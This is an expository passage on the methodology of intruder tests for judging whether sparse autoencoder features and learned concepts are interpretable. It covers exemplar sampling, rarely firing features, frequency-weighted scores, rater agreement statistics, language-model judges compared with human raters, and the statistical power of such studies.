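Paulo and Belrose also ran a version of the test in which all five passages activate the feature. Four come from one decile of activation strength and the intruder from another. If the feature switches on for a single concept, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and a judge should find the intruder about 20% of the time, which is chance. If the feature measures a degree, such as how heated an argument is, the judge should do better the further apart the two deciles are, whichever one supplies the intruder.

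Across 3,700 features, a judge model was right 51% of the time when it had to find one passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest. When it had to find a strong passage among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy was usually near chance when the two deciles were close together.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be simple switches for one concept. The average score of 51% supports this conclusion. If half the features were such switches and scored 20%, the other half would have to average 82%, which is more than people score on ordinary intruders from unrelated text. However, the result doesn't show whether the weak examples are vaguer instances of the same concept, instances of a second concept, or noise.

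The judge may also have used the highlighting. All five passages have genuine highlights, so if strong firings come in longer runs than weak ones, the length of the highlights could reveal the intruder. But that cue should help in both directions, and it can't explain a score below chance.

A more likely reason for the 13%, though only an inference, is that the strong passage is the best example of the theme. Suppose the four weak passages for the measurement feature mark "slice", "a while", "page nine" and "a stone's throw", and the strong one marks "grams". A judge that picks quantities as the likely theme will keep "grams" and reject the weak passage that fits worst. If it did this in a third of the trials and guessed at random in the rest, it would be right 13% of the time.

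The embedding score, which compares passages by similarity, shows the same effect more weakly. It distinguished between examples of the same feature drawn from different deciles with an AUROC of at most 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. It treats the two directions identically by design, so it couldn't have shown the asymmetry between them.

### Top, random or stratified exemplars

Researchers who grade features by their descriptions also have to choose which examples to use. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways to choose them on more than 500 features. A language model wrote each description from 40 passages, drawn from the feature's strongest activations, at random from all its activations, or in equal numbers from each decile of activation strength. The researchers scored every description on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that didn't.

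Descriptions based on the strongest activations did worst on average. They were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that activate it weakly. Random and stratified samples gave very similar results, as expected, because a random sample takes about a tenth of its examples from each decile. Paulo and colleagues point out that the weakness of descriptions based on the strongest activations would not have shown up if the scoring passages had been chosen the same way. An intruder test that uses only the top examples also fails to reveal this weakness.

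The choice between random and stratified draws may affect the score more in an intruder test. If a trial mixes strong and weak exemplars, a vague weak one can look more out of place than the intruder, as the 51% result suggests. Keeping each trial within one decile avoids this and lets the researcher report the deciles separately. A mixed trial is harder but a fairer test of whether one theme covers the whole range from strong to weak exemplars.

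Covering the whole range with human raters can be expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a neuron's activations match the presence of a described concept across an entire image collection. It estimates that having three people label every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. A small random sample would cost less, but it would often contain no instance of the concept.

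Their solution is importance sampling. They show raters the most informative images more often, then correct for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of drawing image *x* in a plain random draw and *q*(*x*) is the probability they actually use, each answer gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

An image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a plain draw therefore counts one tenth as much. Setting *q* from the neuron's activation and a cheap model's guess about whether the concept is present reduced the number of labels needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 30. Using the activation alone also helped considerably, which matters for intruder tests because they have no description for a cheap model to check. A designer could, for example, run extra trials in the deciles where raters disagree most and still give each decile a weight of one tenth in the final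 score.

### Features that never reach the raters

An SAE's average score also depends on which features the researcher tests. In a sample of 10 million tokens, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Fifty intruder trials with four new exemplars each need 200 firings, so nearly a third of the features fired too rarely for a test of that size without repeats.

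These figures depend heavily on the text used. With passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% of the features never fired. With 256-token passages from a collection closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell to 15%. A feature that looks dead may simply respond to a subject that the sampled text doesn't cover.

Researchers usually filter out the rarest features. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) calls a feature "almost dead" if it fires less than once in 100,000 tokens. Such a feature fires fewer than 100 times in 10 million tokens, or fewer than ten times per decile. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows a common protocol that discards any feature with no activations left after its top examples are set aside, so it starts with more than 100 candidates to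 end up with 100. Such filters are hard to avoid, but the resulting average describes only the features that fire often enough to test.

Jedryszek and Crook drew their protein features from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, because an earlier comparison had ended up with high-frequency features, almost none of which were clearly recognisable. They also excluded features that were active nearly everywhere or fired in fewer than ten proteins. The 17 passes out of 141 are therefore not an estimate for the whole dictionary, where the share could well be lower.

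Leaving out very frequent features may matter, because many of them probably aren't just faults of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions of these features from a network's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, very few frequent features appeared. This suggests that the frequent features reflect something in the network. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the network is about the next word.

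An intruder test could easily miss both kinds of function. A 32-token passage often doesn't show where its paragraph began, and it never shows how certain the network was. Other frequent features seem to follow whatever topic is current. One pair of them appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Four examples from four different texts would have no common theme, even if the feature behaves consistently within each text.

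Sun, Stolfo and colleagues strengthened one feature of a pair while the network continued a text, then had a judge model pick which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge's answer was uncertain 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. A low intruder score correctly shows that people can't recognise such a feature from passages in different texts, but it is a poor reason to treat the feature as noise.

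### Weighting features by how often they fire

Most studies give every tested feature the same weight. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this can be misleading, because a few frequent features may make up much of what a researcher sees when looking at an actual prompt. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

weighted score = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

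where *s*ᵢ is the score of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens on which it fires.

Imagine an SAE with 1,000 features. Of these, 990 fire on 0.1% of tokens each, and raters find 80% of their intruders. The other ten fire on 30% of tokens each, and raters do no better than guessing, at 20%. The plain average is 79.4%. On an average token, however, about one of the clear features is active (990 × 0.001 = 0.99) and three of the unclear ones are (10 × 0.3 = 3). The weighted score is

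(0.99 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.20) / 3.99 = 0.35

or 35%. A plain random sample of 100 features would have about a one in three chance of including none of the ten that matter most here. Drawing features in proportion to their frequency solves this, and the simple average of their scores then estimates the weighted one.

Smith and colleagues imagine a more extreme case, in which almost all of an SAE's features each detect one particular pair of neighbouring words, and a small remainder do all the useful reconstruction of the activations. The plain average of the features' scores would be excellent, although the SAE would have explained almost nothing.

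Ordinary training does little to prevent this. A common penalty depends only on how many features fire on the average token, so ten features that fire on 30% of tokens receive the same total penalty as 3,000 that fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of a feature's frequency. It removed most of the very frequent features and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

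One study compared several types of SAE using scores based on descriptions. The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages fell for nearly all types as more features fired per token, though they eventually improved for SAEs trained with a new penalty. At every level of sparsity, features that fired more often tended to have lower scores.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether frequent features should be removed, since some may have meanings nobody has yet understood. They also suspect that the new penalty may only split a frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as unclear. Such splitting would not improve the weighted score, because ten features that each fire on 3% of tokens carry the same total weight as one that fires on 30%.

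For someone searching a dictionary for a rare but dangerous behaviour, the plain average is a better guide than the frequency-weighted one, because the features they care about hardly affect the weighted score. A feature's importance to the network's output is also not proportional to how often it fires, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) grades the 100 most important features separately from 100 random ones. In one language model with 1.4 billion parameters, descriptions of the most important features had an AUROC of only 0.55, or 0.67 when the describing and scoring models swapped roles. A change to the SAE's training raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.74. A random sample from a large dictionary would contain few of those features, so it could easily miss both the low scores and the improvement.

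## Agreement among novices, experts and language models

An intruder score depends on the raters as well as the concept. In Fel and colleagues' test of CRAFT, people who worked in machine learning found 70% of the intruders and other volunteers found 61%. Researchers often report how well their raters agreed to reassure readers, but "agreement" has at least three meanings in this literature, and high agreement in any of these senses doesn't guarantee that the raters were right.

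### Same answers, similar scores and shared names

Suppose Ann and Ben do the same 20 trials on the feature for units of measurement. The most direct way to compare their answers is to count how often they picked the same passage. Prouteau and colleagues report 80.3% agreement of this kind for their philosophy students on the intruder task.

Other studies correlate the raters' scores across many concepts. Hoyle and colleagues compared each rater's scores for a set of topics with the average of the other raters' scores and found a mean correlation of 0.75. Raters can have well-correlated scores and still give different answers. If Ann and Ben each find 12 of the same 20 intruders, they may have all 12 in common or only four. Their scores can also differ widely. If Ann scores 90%, 70% and 50% on three features and Ben scores 60%, 45% and 30%, the correlation is 1. With a pass mark of 50%, all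 three features would pass based on Ann's answers, but only one based on Ben's.

Ann and Ben may also agree or disagree on the concept's name. Both could find every intruder while Ann thinks the theme is "units" and Ben thinks it is "quantities".

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Raters who guess will sometimes pick the same passage. Two of them will match 20% of the time with five options and 50% of the time with two. Fleiss' kappa, named after the statistician Joseph Fleiss, corrects for this. If *n* raters do a trial and *n*ⱼ of them pick option *j*, the share of pairs of raters who agree is

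*P* = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Averaging this over all trials gives *P̄*. The agreement expected by chance is *P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all answers that went to option *j*. Kappa is then

κ = (*P̄* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. (Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, follows the same idea but can also handle missing answers and graded ratings.)

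Here are four imaginary trials with five raters:

| Trial | Position of the intruder | Raters' answers | Correct | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4 | 60% |
| D | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0% |

On average, 65% of pairs of raters agree. The five positions received 1, 2, 6, 6 and 5 of the 20 answers, so *P*ₑ is 0.255 and kappa is (0.65 − 0.255)/0.745, or 0.53. The raters found half of the intruders.

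In trial B, passage 4 might be "He lost a **stone** over the winter" and the intruder "Forty **soldiers** crossed the bridge". Raters who don't know that a stone is a British unit of weight would all pick passage 4. If all five had picked the soldiers instead, their accuracy would have risen from 50% to 75%, but kappa would still be 0.53 because it only compares the raters' answers with one another. Agreement can therefore be high even when accuracy is low. In Chang and colleagues' study, the raters who picked "taxis" out of a political topic agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

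A study should therefore report accuracy and agreement together, as *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) did for three annotators who looked for intruders among words such as naval, industrial, technological, marine and identity. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) also compared how often annotators agreed on the intruder with how often they agreed on some other word. It tested directions chosen to be statistically independent of one another. Annotators agreed on the intruder more often for these directions than for the original embedding dimensions, and the ratio of right to wrong agreement was also higher. This ratio is useful because scattered answers suggest that the annotators saw no theme, whereas agreement on a wrong word suggests that they saw one and that an exemplar didn't seem to fit it.

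Similar raw percentages can hide large differences in agreement beyond chance. Prouteau and colleagues' students had almost the same raw agreement on word mixing (77.1%) as on the intruder task, but kappa was 0.27 for word mixing and 0.69 for intruders. This is partly because word mixing has only two options, so random answers match half the time. However, a chance level of 50% would give a kappa of 0.54, not 0.27. Either the students gave one of the two answers about 80% of the time, or 77.1% is not the share of pairs who agreed. It might, for example, be the average share of students who sided with the majority, which would be 69% if all five guessed.

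### Experts and novices

The percentages that Fel and colleagues report for CRAFT's concepts correspond to 379 correct answers out of 540 for the 36 experts and 339 out of 555 for the 37 non-experts. All the participants were unpaid volunteers. The paper includes no significance test for the difference between the groups.

The nine-point gap is larger than the five or six points each group gained from CRAFT's sub-concepts, the improvement Fel and colleagues were looking for. A different mix of volunteers could therefore have changed the score more than the sub-concepts did. This matters most when comparing scores from separate studies, since one may have recruited colleagues and the other crowd workers.

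It isn't clear why the experts did better. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of pictured objects such as chain saws. They may be used to the way networks group image crops by texture or shape, or they may have tried harder at a task from their own field. Since the volunteers chose to take part, the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as age or experience with online tests.

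The knowledge that raters need is easier to identify in tests of topics. In each intruder trial, Hoyle and colleagues asked people whether they knew most of the words and, if not, whether they could still answer confidently. People said they knew most of the words over 90% of the time for topics from LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, the model with the best automatic scores. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers of people who didn't know most of the words, D-VAE's intruder score rose substantially.

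Whether to drop those answers depends on who will use the topics. A naval historian searching an archive would want a topic about conning towers, turrets and boilers, and it doesn't matter if a random crowd worker fails to recognise it. If the topics are meant for the general public, the low score is correct. Dropping answers also changes who rates the topics, more so for D-VAE than for the other models, so the models' filtered scores are no longer based on the same people.

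Unfamiliar words don't always make a trial harder. One of D-VAE's *New York Times* topics consists of terms from company earnings reports, such as inc, 6mo, otc, rev, qtr and outst. People gave it an average rating of only 1.60 out of 3, yet 77% found its intruder. An ordinary word would stand out among these abbreviations even to someone who didn't know what they meant.

As with the topic drawn from property listings, knowing the words isn't always enough. Another topic includes condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed and "board of directors". People rated it 2.60 out of 3, but only 23% found the intruder. Many may have picked "board of directors", which seems out of place to anyone who doesn't know that companies and charities publish death notices in the newspaper. Asking people whether they know the words would not detect this problem, because what they lack is knowledge of the collection.

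Tests in specialised fields need raters who know the field. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) says it is difficult and slow to recruit people who know enough medicine for word intrusion tests. The study replaced human raters with a dataset of medical terms already sorted into categories. Every dimension can then be scored, but a dimension can score well only if it matches a category in the dataset.

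*DeepMiner* (2018) recruited medical experts to examine units in a network that classifies mammograms. For each unit, an expert saw dozens of the image patches that activated it most and could view the whole mammogram that a patch came from. At least one expert named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units. This standard is generous because the total can only rise as more experts take part. Three experts who each named a different random 37% of the units would together cover about 75% of them, the same share as in the study, even though they would rarely have named the same unit. A better measure would be how often two experts independently gave a unit the same name.

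None of these studies gave specialists and lay people the same intruder trials. Prouteau and colleagues, for instance, recruited only students with training in the philosophy of science, so their results show what such students can recognise but not how much the training helped.

### Shared names and confidence

When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to name groups of image segments in one word, 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common words. People scored 99% on the intruder test in the same study, so they were far better at seeing that the images belonged together than at agreeing on a name.

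Of 30 people who named one group of images, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The most common name therefore has a share of 63%, but two people chosen at random would have given the same name only about 46% of the time, assuming that the other three all wrote something different. Scores based on the most common name look higher than scores based on pairs, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

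The people who wrote "person" and those who wrote "face" would presumably have found the same intruders, since an image of a tyre fits neither description. But their names lead to different predictions about the network, because someone who thinks the concept is "person" should expect it to include hands and legs. Disagreement about names can therefore reveal an ambiguity even when intruder scores are nearly perfect. It can also exaggerate the ambiguity, because two people with the same idea may choose words of different generality, such as "dog" and "animal".

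People can agree on a wrong name. For example, everyone may call a feather detector "bird". Colin and colleagues therefore scored agreement separately from how well each description fitted the images. Their agreement scores are average similarities, not percentages of people who gave the same name.

Their raters were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last or second to last of the six networks on every other measure. Confidence correlated with fit at 0.34 and with agreement at 0.30. These correlations seem to be across individual features, since ranking the six networks by their published averages gives 0.26 for fit and −0.20 for agreement. Confidence may therefore be a weak sign that a person has described a particular feature well, but it does not indicate which network has the clearest features.

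Low confidence is still useful when combined with the other scores. If people disagree about a feature and say they are unsure, the feature probably looks ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions fit the images badly, they have probably seen a pattern that isn't there.

### Comparing judge models with people

Language models make it affordable to run thousands of intruder trials. Jedryszek and Crook paid about $29 for all 5,640 of the trials in their protein study. Paulo and Belrose accept a judge model as a substitute for human raters only if its scores correlate strongly with theirs, and they tested five models in this way:

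| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do better. Claude's result hardly changed as the study grew, from 0.85 with 56 features in the July 2025 preprint to 0.83 with 105. The larger set is enough to show a clear gap between the smallest model and the other four, but not to establish the order of those four.

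Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, compared with 20% for guessing, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with people's scores. A correlation therefore reveals little about a judge's ability, because a judge can do slightly better on the features that people find easy and still fail most of the trials.

Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves. They knew how the trials worked, including how the highlighting in the intruder was chosen, and they had seen many SAE features before. Given the gap between experts and novices in CRAFT's test, other people might well have scored lower than their average of 64%, by an amount that may vary between features.

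To check that the human scores were consistent, the two raters compared their answers on 40 features, with three to five trials each. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for so few trials, because a score from four trials can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 25 points, two equally good raters working on separate trials would have a correlation of only about 0.6. The two raters probably answered the same trials, in which case some of the 0.87 comes from individual trials that were easy or hard for both. The correlation would then be good evidence that they responded alike to the same passages, but weaker evidence that three to five trials are enough to score a feature.

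On those 40 features, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one author's and 0.69 with the other's. Claude therefore agreed with one author about as closely as the two authors agreed with each other. Two people are too few to show how much raters in general differ.

Claude also tended to give features lower scores than the human raters did. Paulo and Belrose find this encouraging because it suggests that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. That inference is reasonable for the average feature, but a judge could miss some themes that people notice, pick up cues that people ignore, and still give lower scores on average.

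### When people and models use the same shortcut

A high correlation shows that a judge and people find the same features easy, but not that either has understood them. In the protein trials, for example, a rule based only on the marked amino acids matched the judge's accuracy. If people had done those trials, they might have used the same rule, since a person can see a row of marked histidines as easily as a model can. Their scores would then have agreed closely with the judge's, even if neither had noticed any biological context.

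The same could happen with ordinary text. A feature that fires on one word is easy for everyone, while one that fires on many different words is harder. A sample that includes both kinds will produce a substantial correlation even if the judge only matches words. To rule this out, a researcher could calculate the correlation separately for features that fire on many different words, or use trials in which matching words leads to a wrong answer.

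Comparing answers trial by trial would also help. If two raters both miss the intruder in a five-option trial and their mistakes are unrelated, they will pick the same wrong passage a quarter of the time. If a person and a judge pick the same wrong passage much more often than that, the same thing is misleading both of them. Correlations between per-feature scores can't show this, because the scores count only right answers.

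The four larger judges' scores also correlated more strongly with one another, mostly between 0.85 and 0.90, than with the human raters' scores. This may mean that language models share tendencies that people don't have. A more mundane explanation is that the human scores are noisier, which lowers any correlation with them, because the people did only 10 to 20 trials per feature and each judge did at least 50.

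### Judges and specialists

Two newer studies compare judge models with specialists, but neither uses an intruder test. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a large Qwen3 model separately decided whether each of 723 candidate features was valid. The psychologists settled their disagreements by discussion before their answers were compared with the model's.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
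|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The study emphasises that the model kept 103 of the psychologists' 138 features, or about 75%. But the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that the model accepted. The two agreed on 505 of the 723 features, or 70%, whereas rejecting every feature would have produced 81% agreement with the psychologists. Kappa is 0.27. A model like this can shorten the list that experts have to read, but it loses a quarter of the good features and can't replace the experts. The study's final procedure therefore has a psychologist check the model's labels and refer uncertain cases to all three psychologists.

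This judge was more lenient than people, whereas Paulo and Belrose's judge gave lower scores than people did. The difference in task may explain this. A model asked whether a feature is valid can say yes too readily, but in an intruder trial it has to pick one passage, and leniency doesn't help it pick the right one. That is a good reason to prefer intruder trials when the rater is a language model.

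*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) compares a judge model with a pathologist on 47 explanations of classifiers that examine tissue slides. Both ranked the four explanation methods in the same order by average F1 score. Their averages differed by at most 0.03 for three of the methods, but for the best method, SCOPE, the pathologist's average was 0.44 and the judge's was 0.52. SCOPE's lead over the next method was 0.18 with the pathologist and 0.28 with the judge. With only 11 or 12 explanations per method, this difference could be due to chance. The study also used only one pathologist, so it doesn't measure how much pathologists differ from one another.

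### How the judge's settings change the score

A judge model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the features. Jedryszek and Crook first limited their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 16 tokens of output per trial. On 20 features known to track single amino acids, it found 17% of the intruders, no better than guessing. It found 97% when they raised the limit to 512 tokens.

The features were the same in both cases. Under the tight limit, the model didn't have room to reason before answering, and the program that processed its output was written to read little more than a number. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 13% for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 86%, because it tended to reply with just the number. With 512 tokens, all three models scored 96% or 97%. Opus's large lead under the tight limit therefore came mainly from replying in the expected format, not from judging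 proteins better.

Jedryszek and Crook discovered the problem because they were suspicious of an early trial run in which nearly every feature scored close to chance. They write that without the 20 known features, the result would have looked just like a set of features that nobody could interpret. The same check would help explain Llama 3.1 8B's score of 27% in Paulo and Belrose's study. If the model also failed on features with an obvious theme, the low score would reflect the model or its settings, not the features.

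The larger limit of 512 tokens may still have been too small for some trials. Jedryszek and Crook observed that the judge gave short, confident answers about simple amino-acid detectors but often reached the limit while reasoning about ambiguous features. Its answers averaged 473 tokens for the features whose directions varied most between training runs. The 20 control features were all simple, so their 97% doesn't show that 512 tokens are enough for a feature whose theme takes longer to work out. Repeating some of the ambiguous trials with a much higher limit would settle this.

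The wording of the prompt mattered less. Accuracy on the control features was about 96% with three versions of the instructions and 85% with an independently written paraphrase. This 11-point difference could still distort a comparison between studies that use different prompts.

The judge was correct in 28% of trials with the intruder first and 40% with it last. Its overall accuracy was 34%, which by the usual correction for guessing implies that it identified the intruder without guessing in about 18% of trials. If that rate was the same for every intruder position, the judge picked the last passage in roughly 27% of its guesses and the first in roughly 12%. This position bias should be smaller for a feature with a clear theme, because the judge would guess less often.

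Even with random shuffling, some features will get more favorable intruder positions than others, but the effect is small. Suppose a feature has 24 trials, and three more intruders than usual appear first instead of last. Its expected score falls by 1.5 percentage points (3 × 0.12/24).

The study of independent components removes the imbalance by showing each group of words five times, with the intruder in a different place each time. It counts the intruder as found only if the model is right at least three times. A model that always picks the last word is right once in five and fails. A model that guesses independently each time passes about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single trial, so these scores need a different correction for guessing. The procedure also takes five times as many calls to the model. For the same number of calls, shuffled trials with new examples are usually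 better, because they also average out the variation caused by the choice of examples.

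## How many trials, raters and concepts a study needs

Suppose a rater does ten five-option trials on the feature for units of measurement and finds six of the intruders. A rater who guesses every time will find two on average, but may find more by luck. With *m* options, the probability of at least *c* correct guesses in *n* trials is

P(*X* ≥ *c*) = Σₓ C(*n*, *x*)(1/*m*)ˣ(1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where the sum runs from *x* = *c* to *n*, and C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* trials out of *n*. Here, the probability is 12% for four or more correct answers and 3.3% for five or more. The rater therefore needs five to beat chance at the usual 5% level. This calculation is called a binomial test.

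Six correct answers pass the test but leave the feature's true accuracy very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%. The test also misses many good features. If raters' true accuracy on a feature is 50%, they will get five or more right only 62% of the time, which is the test's statistical power (the probability that it detects an effect that exists).

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Power if true accuracy is 30% | Power if true accuracy is 50% | 95% interval if 60% are correct |
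|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 62% | 31–83% |
| 20 | 8 | 23% | 87% | 39–78% |
| 50 | 16 | 43% | over 99% | 46–72% |
| 100 | 28 | 70% | over 99% | 50–69% |

Fifty trials are plenty to show that a fairly clear feature beats chance, but too few to tell a feature at 50% from one at 70%. Even 100 trials will often miss a faint theme.

In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose sorted features into five 20-point bands of accuracy, although some features had only eight human trials. Even with 14 trials, a feature whose true accuracy is 70%, the middle of its band, will land in that band only 62% of the time. The average accuracy over all features is much more reliable than the band assigned to any one feature.

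### Testing thousands of features

False positives add up when a researcher tests a whole dictionary. Suppose raters complete ten trials for each of 10,000 features. Their true accuracy is 50% on 1,000 of the features, and they can only guess on the other 9,000, which have no visible theme. About 623 of the 1,000 good features will pass the binomial test, along with about 295 of the 9,000 others, so nearly a third of the passes will be false.

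The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A feature would then need nine correct answers out of ten, and only about 11 of the 1,000 good features would get that many. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It is meant to limit the expected share of false passes among all passes, which is usually what someone searching a dictionary cares about.

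More trials help more than either correction. With 50 trials per feature and a requirement of 20 correct answers, about 940 of the good features would pass and only about eight of the others. Screening every feature with a few trials and retesting those that pass takes fewer trials overall. The retest should use new trials, because selection inflates the first scores. For example, features with a true accuracy of 50% that pass the ten-trial test will have scored 60% on average.

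The 50% pass mark that Jedryszek and Crook used for protein features is much stricter than a test against chance. With 24 to 54 trials per feature (median 42), guessing would almost never reach it. Only 17 of the 141 features reached 50%, while 61 beat chance at the 5% level. Guessing alone would have produced at most about seven of those 61, so the judge model detected some pattern in many features that missed the pass mark.

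A feature whose true accuracy is below the pass mark can still pass by luck, and this is more likely with fewer trials. A feature with a true accuracy of 40% has a 21% chance of reaching 50% in 24 trials and a 9% chance in 54 trials. A good feature can also fail by luck. One protein feature scored 42% and failed, yet its description as a detector of zinc-binding sites held up when Jedryszek and Crook checked it. Even with 54 trials, the interval around 42% would run from 30% to 55%.

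### Why 1,250 answers can be worth 216

Suppose a study compares two methods of finding concepts. It tests 50 concepts from each method and collects 25 answers per concept, or 1,250 answers per method. The standard test for a difference between two percentages treats these answers as independent.

The 25 answers about one concept aren't independent, because they all depend on how clear that concept is. If the concept is a group of tyres that anyone would recognise, 25 correct answers are strong evidence that this concept is clear but weak evidence about the method's other concepts. Answers from the same rater are also related, because a careful rater will do better than a bored one on most trials.

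The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly answers in a group resemble one another. Collecting *n* answers per concept multiplies the variance of the average, compared with independent answers, by

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ

Suppose the concepts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of about 72%. The variance between concepts is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total variance of a single answer is about 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.20, so ρ is 0.2. With 25 answers per concept, the multiplier is 5.8, and 1,250 answers are only as informative as 216 independent ones. The standard test would then produce a significant difference between two equally good methods about 42% of the time.

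A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both kinds of grouping. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that rater *i* finds the intruder for concept *j*, the model is

log[*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁*M*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

where *M*ⱼ is 1 if the concept comes from the new method and 0 if it comes from the old one. The term *u*ᵢ is the rater's skill and *v*ⱼ is the concept's clarity. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how wide those curves are. The effect of the method is β₁, and its standard error reflects the number of raters and concepts as well as the number of answers.

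The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The same β₁ therefore produces different gains in percentage points, depending on the starting probability. If β₀ is 0.85 and β₁ is 0.25, an average rater improves from 70% to 75% on an average concept. The same rater improves from 46% to 52% on a hard concept with *v*ⱼ = −1, and from 86% to 89% on an easy one with *v*ⱼ = +1. If each rater judges both methods, the model should also let the method's effect vary between raters.

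A simpler solution is to calculate one score per concept and compare those scores. Another is to resample whole concepts when estimating uncertainty, as Jedryszek and Crook did. They found that judging only the features that recurred across training runs reduced the number of requests per passing feature by a factor of 4.4, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 8.5. Their 5,640 trials covered only 141 features.

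### Detecting a difference of five points

How large must a study be to detect an improvement from 70% to 75%? If every answer were independent, about 1,250 per method would give 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With *J* concepts per method and *n* answers per concept, the standard error of the difference is instead roughly

SE = √(2[τ² + (*p*(1 − *p*) − τ²)/*n*]/*J*)

where τ is the standard deviation of the concepts' true accuracies. The table uses the same numbers as before, with τ = 0.2 and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2. For now it leaves out differences between raters.

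| Concepts per method | Answers per concept | Answers per method | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 21% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 23% |
| 250 | 5 | 1,250 | 55% |
| 1,250 | 1 | 1,250 | 80% |
| 300 | 25 | 7,500 | 81% |

Quadrupling the answers on the same 50 concepts barely raises the study's power. Even unlimited answers would raise it to only 24%, because they would give the exact accuracy of those 50 concepts but little information about the rest. Spreading the original 1,250 answers over more concepts raises power a great deal and takes no extra rater time.

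Differences between raters have a similar effect. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in mean accuracy between two separate groups of 30 raters has a standard error of 2.6 points from this variation alone, however many trials each person does. Having the same people judge both methods removes most of this error.

These results apply to claims about methods. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular feature has a theme needs many trials on that feature, and trials on other features hardly help.

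### Novices and experts in CRAFT's test

Fel and colleagues had every volunteer judge both CRAFT's concepts and its narrower sub-concepts. Sub-concepts raised accuracy by 5.9 points among the 37 novices (*p* = 0.043) and by 4.6 points among the 36 experts (*p* = 0.18). These results don't show that sub-concepts help novices but not experts, because the two gains are similar even though only one is statistically significant.

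The data don't support that conclusion. The right comparison is between the two gains, which differ by only 1.3 points. If both *p*-values come from ordinary two-sided tests, the gains have standard errors of about 2.9 and 3.4 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to 10 points, so sub-concepts may help novices more, help experts more or help both equally. Combining the groups gives an average gain of about 5.4 points with a *p*-value near 0.02, which is better evidence of a general improvement than either group provides alone.

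Testing each group separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. If sub-concepts made no difference to anyone, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one of the two tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

Fel and colleagues don't say how many different concepts the 15 trials in each condition covered. If everyone saw the same 15 concepts and 15 sub-concepts, chance differences in difficulty could produce a standard error of up to about 7 points, assuming the same 20-point spread as above. The error would be smaller if sub-concepts tend to be as easy or hard as the concepts they came from. With so few concepts, though, the study could show that these sub-concepts were clearer without showing that CRAFT's sub-concepts usually are.

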